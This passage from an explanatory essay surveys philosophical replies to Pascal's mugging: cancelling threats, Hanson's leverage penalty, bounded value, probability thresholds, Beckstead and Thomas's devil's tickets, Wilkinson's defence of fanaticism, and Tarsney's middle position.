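A credence can still reasonably be far below one in a million. The credence that 1,000 coin tosses produced one particular jumbled sequence, for example, should be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the argument for that figure is mistaken, perhaps because the coin is biased, the mistake gives us no reason to favour this sequence over the others. The probability of the sequence if the argument fails, P(X | not-A), is therefore tiny too. The same applies to the mugger up to a point, since most ways of being wrong about magic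 would not give this particular stranger power over 10³⁰ lives. But we cannot calculate a probability for the mugger's claim as we can for the coin sequence, so we have to judge what would be true if we were badly mistaken.

Being unsure of the right credence does not solve the problem either. If you think 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ are equally likely to be right, their average is about 5 × 10⁻²¹, so the expected number of deaths is still about five billion.

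### Threats that cancel

Perhaps the stranger will kill the 10³⁰ people only if you *do* pay. If this is exactly as probable as the original threat, the two possibilities cancel out and you can keep your five pounds. Ord and colleagues make this reply to the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Without a mechanism linking pencils to disaster, it seems just as likely that the world would end because somebody *didn't* drop one.

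But the stranger has made a specific threat, and a tiny imbalance brings back the problem. If the opposite threat is less probable by one part in a million, the two credences differ by 10⁻²⁶, and with 10³⁰ lives at stake that is an expected difference of 10,000 lives.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether refusing to pay makes the threatened deaths more likely. One asked why it would not make them less likely instead. Another replied that the mugger had said it would make them more likely, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third thought that someone who opens with an outrageous and profitable lie is not a typical person. That is a good reason to distrust the mugger, but it does not show that the mugger's words carry no information. To argue that the two possibilities cancel out, we have to claim that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1,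 and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

### A credence that falls in proportion to the stakes

Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* traces another reply to a comment the economist Robin Hanson left under Yudkowsky's post. Hanson proposed that the number of people who get hurt has little to do with what a random person claims they can cause. One way to make this precise is to consider how unusual your position would be. If the lives of 10³⁰ people depend on one person's decision, at most one person in 10³⁰ is making that decision. So before considering the evidence, your credence that you are that person should be no more than about 10⁻³⁰.

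The credence now falls as fast as the stakes rise. If the rest of the stranger's story has a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is

10³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹

or a billionth of a life. A larger threat would leave this unchanged, so the stranger has no reason to make one.

Only extremely strong evidence can overcome this prior. Suppose the stranger opens a door in the air and shows you the 10³⁰ people. If you had a one in a trillion chance of hallucinating such a scene, seeing it would multiply the odds that the threat is real by at most a trillion, and you should still be almost certain that it is false. Such doubt may be the right response to magic. But suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for the Earth, and deflecting it would allow a hundred trillion people to be born. By the same reasoning, they should start out extremely doubtful that they are among the few people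 whose choices matter so much.

The penalty also depends on a rule about which person you should think you are, much like the centre indifference that Dogramaci and Schoenfield rejected. Yudkowsky considered a related penalty on hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. He asked whether he should then believe that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since that would take less computing.

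### A limit on how much anything can matter

Some philosophers and economists deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose no outcome can matter more than a trillion times as much as saving one life. A threat with a credence of 10⁻²⁰ then counts for at most a hundred-millionth as much as saving one life, however many people the stranger mentions.

*Evaluating the Infinite* notes that, with a limit on value, an additional happy life could not have the same positive value no matter how many other happy lives there were. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that if enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to the limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then make almost no difference to the world's value.

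They also describe a choice between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the limit, the extra years in B are worth less than one second of misery, so A is better, though hardly anyone would choose it.

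A limit on value does not even prevent long shots from being favored. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, so further benefits add almost no value. The utopia's people might therefore have to prefer a policy that helps a few of them only if the conspiracy happened over one that helps everyone if, as is almost certain, it did not.

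### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest policy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. Smith argues that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he concludes that this margin lets us also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero.

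Wilkinson (2020) replies in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore probabilities below one in a million, we may also ignore those below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually all probabilities. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the margin varies from one decision to another, which avoids this result but no longer guarantees that we can ignore the mugger.

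Monton argues from the fact that we live only once. Expected value is a good guide for someone who makes the same kind of bet repeatedly, because gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for bets with a one in 10²⁰ chance of winning to average out. Wilkinson finds this reasonable when a person's choices affect only their own life. When the lives of others are at stake, he points out, countless people are making such choices, and with enough of them even extremely unlikely bets will sometimes succeed.

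Any threshold for ignoring improbable outcomes also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas note that a one in two chance of ten happy years covers a vast number of slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely improbable, so someone who ignored every improbable outcome would have to ignore all of them. They repair the rule by ignoring only a gamble's best and worst results, when their total probability falls below the threshold, except to break ties. But if the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, the repaired rule counts it as no better than a chance of creating a single life when that chance is slightly above the threshold.

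The threshold would also have to suit very different cases. If it were one in 100,000, we could ignore a one in a million chance that a collider would destroy the Earth. If it were below one in a million, we would have to consider that risk, but more of a mugger's claims would also count, and any credence just above the threshold can still be multiplied by stakes of any size.

### The devil's tickets

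Beckstead and Thomas show that these difficulties extend beyond the replies people have tried. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers 100 years at 0.999², and each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, and the person makes 50,000 of them.

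| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

The person dies that night. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse a trade somewhere, and so pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they call the willingness to accept every trade recklessness. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They show that every policy for ranking gambles must be timid, be reckless or break this principle, even if it does not involve calculating expected values.

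Limiting value and ignoring small probabilities are both timid policies. Hanson's reply does not apply here, because the story fixes the probabilities. His penalty is a reason to doubt the mugger, but it does not help us decide what to do about a tiny probability that we accept.

Recklessness causes problems besides paying muggers. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A reckless person who values the units without limit would rather play than take any finite prize. So whatever they win, they would swap it for another go, although they know the next result will be finite too. *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns the gamble a definite infinite value, so that a 1/2 chance of playing is worth half as much as playing. This avoids the odd result of the usual calculation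 that the two are worth the same, but the gamble is still worth more than any finite prize.

Reckless people would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants having to divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value, which they are nearly certain is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend almost everything on the search and never stop, because they could never be completely sure it would fail.

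### Letting tiny probabilities dominate

Wilkinson accepts the reckless policy, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent a death from malaria, or to research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He argues that funding the research is better.

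He puts little trust in the feeling that this is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

Wilkinson's most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose you care about the total value of everything that ever happens, and you think that some tiny chance of a vast benefit is no better than a modest benefit for certain. You are also unsure how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. Wilkinson proves that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, and you add it to both options, the long shot gives you at least as high a chance as the certain benefit of reaching any given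 total, and a higher chance of reaching some totals. You should therefore prefer the long shot.

But you could spend years studying the Indus Valley until you knew exactly how good life there had been. Whatever you learned, you would go back to thinking the long shot was no better. So you would be choosing the long shot now, knowing that any answer would change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. People who put a limit on value avoid this inconsistency, but only because, on their view, facts about the Indus Valley can change which option is better today.

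In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell objects that the general principles behind this argument, and behind Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant galaxies, also conflict with fanaticism. Two separate plays of the St Petersburg gamble, A and B, are equally good. But a fanatic who learned the result of B, whatever it was, would prefer A, and so knows in advance that learning the result would overturn the judgement that the two are equally good.

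Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), the most recent full treatment, takes a middle position. Fanaticism leads to gambles like St Petersburg, while attempts to avoid it completely lead almost inevitably to circular rankings. Tarsney concludes that rational people may differ, from fairly fanatical to fairly unfanatical, and that only the most extreme versions of either view are irrational. He also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe, like that about the Indus Valley, will often lead even unfanatical people to act as if they were maximising expected value.

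One of Tarsney's examples is the risk from asteroids more than ten kilometres wide. Such asteroids strike the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is roughly one in 1.5 million, and Tarsney asks how much we should spend to prevent one. Someone may reasonably pay for asteroid defences and still refuse the mugger. Scientists can estimate the rate of impacts from past ones and revise the risk by searching the sky, while Pascal had no evidence for his answer of "one in 10 quadrillion". But this justifies treating the two cases differently only if we may give less weight to probabilities based on so little evidence, and strict expected value maximisation does not allow that.
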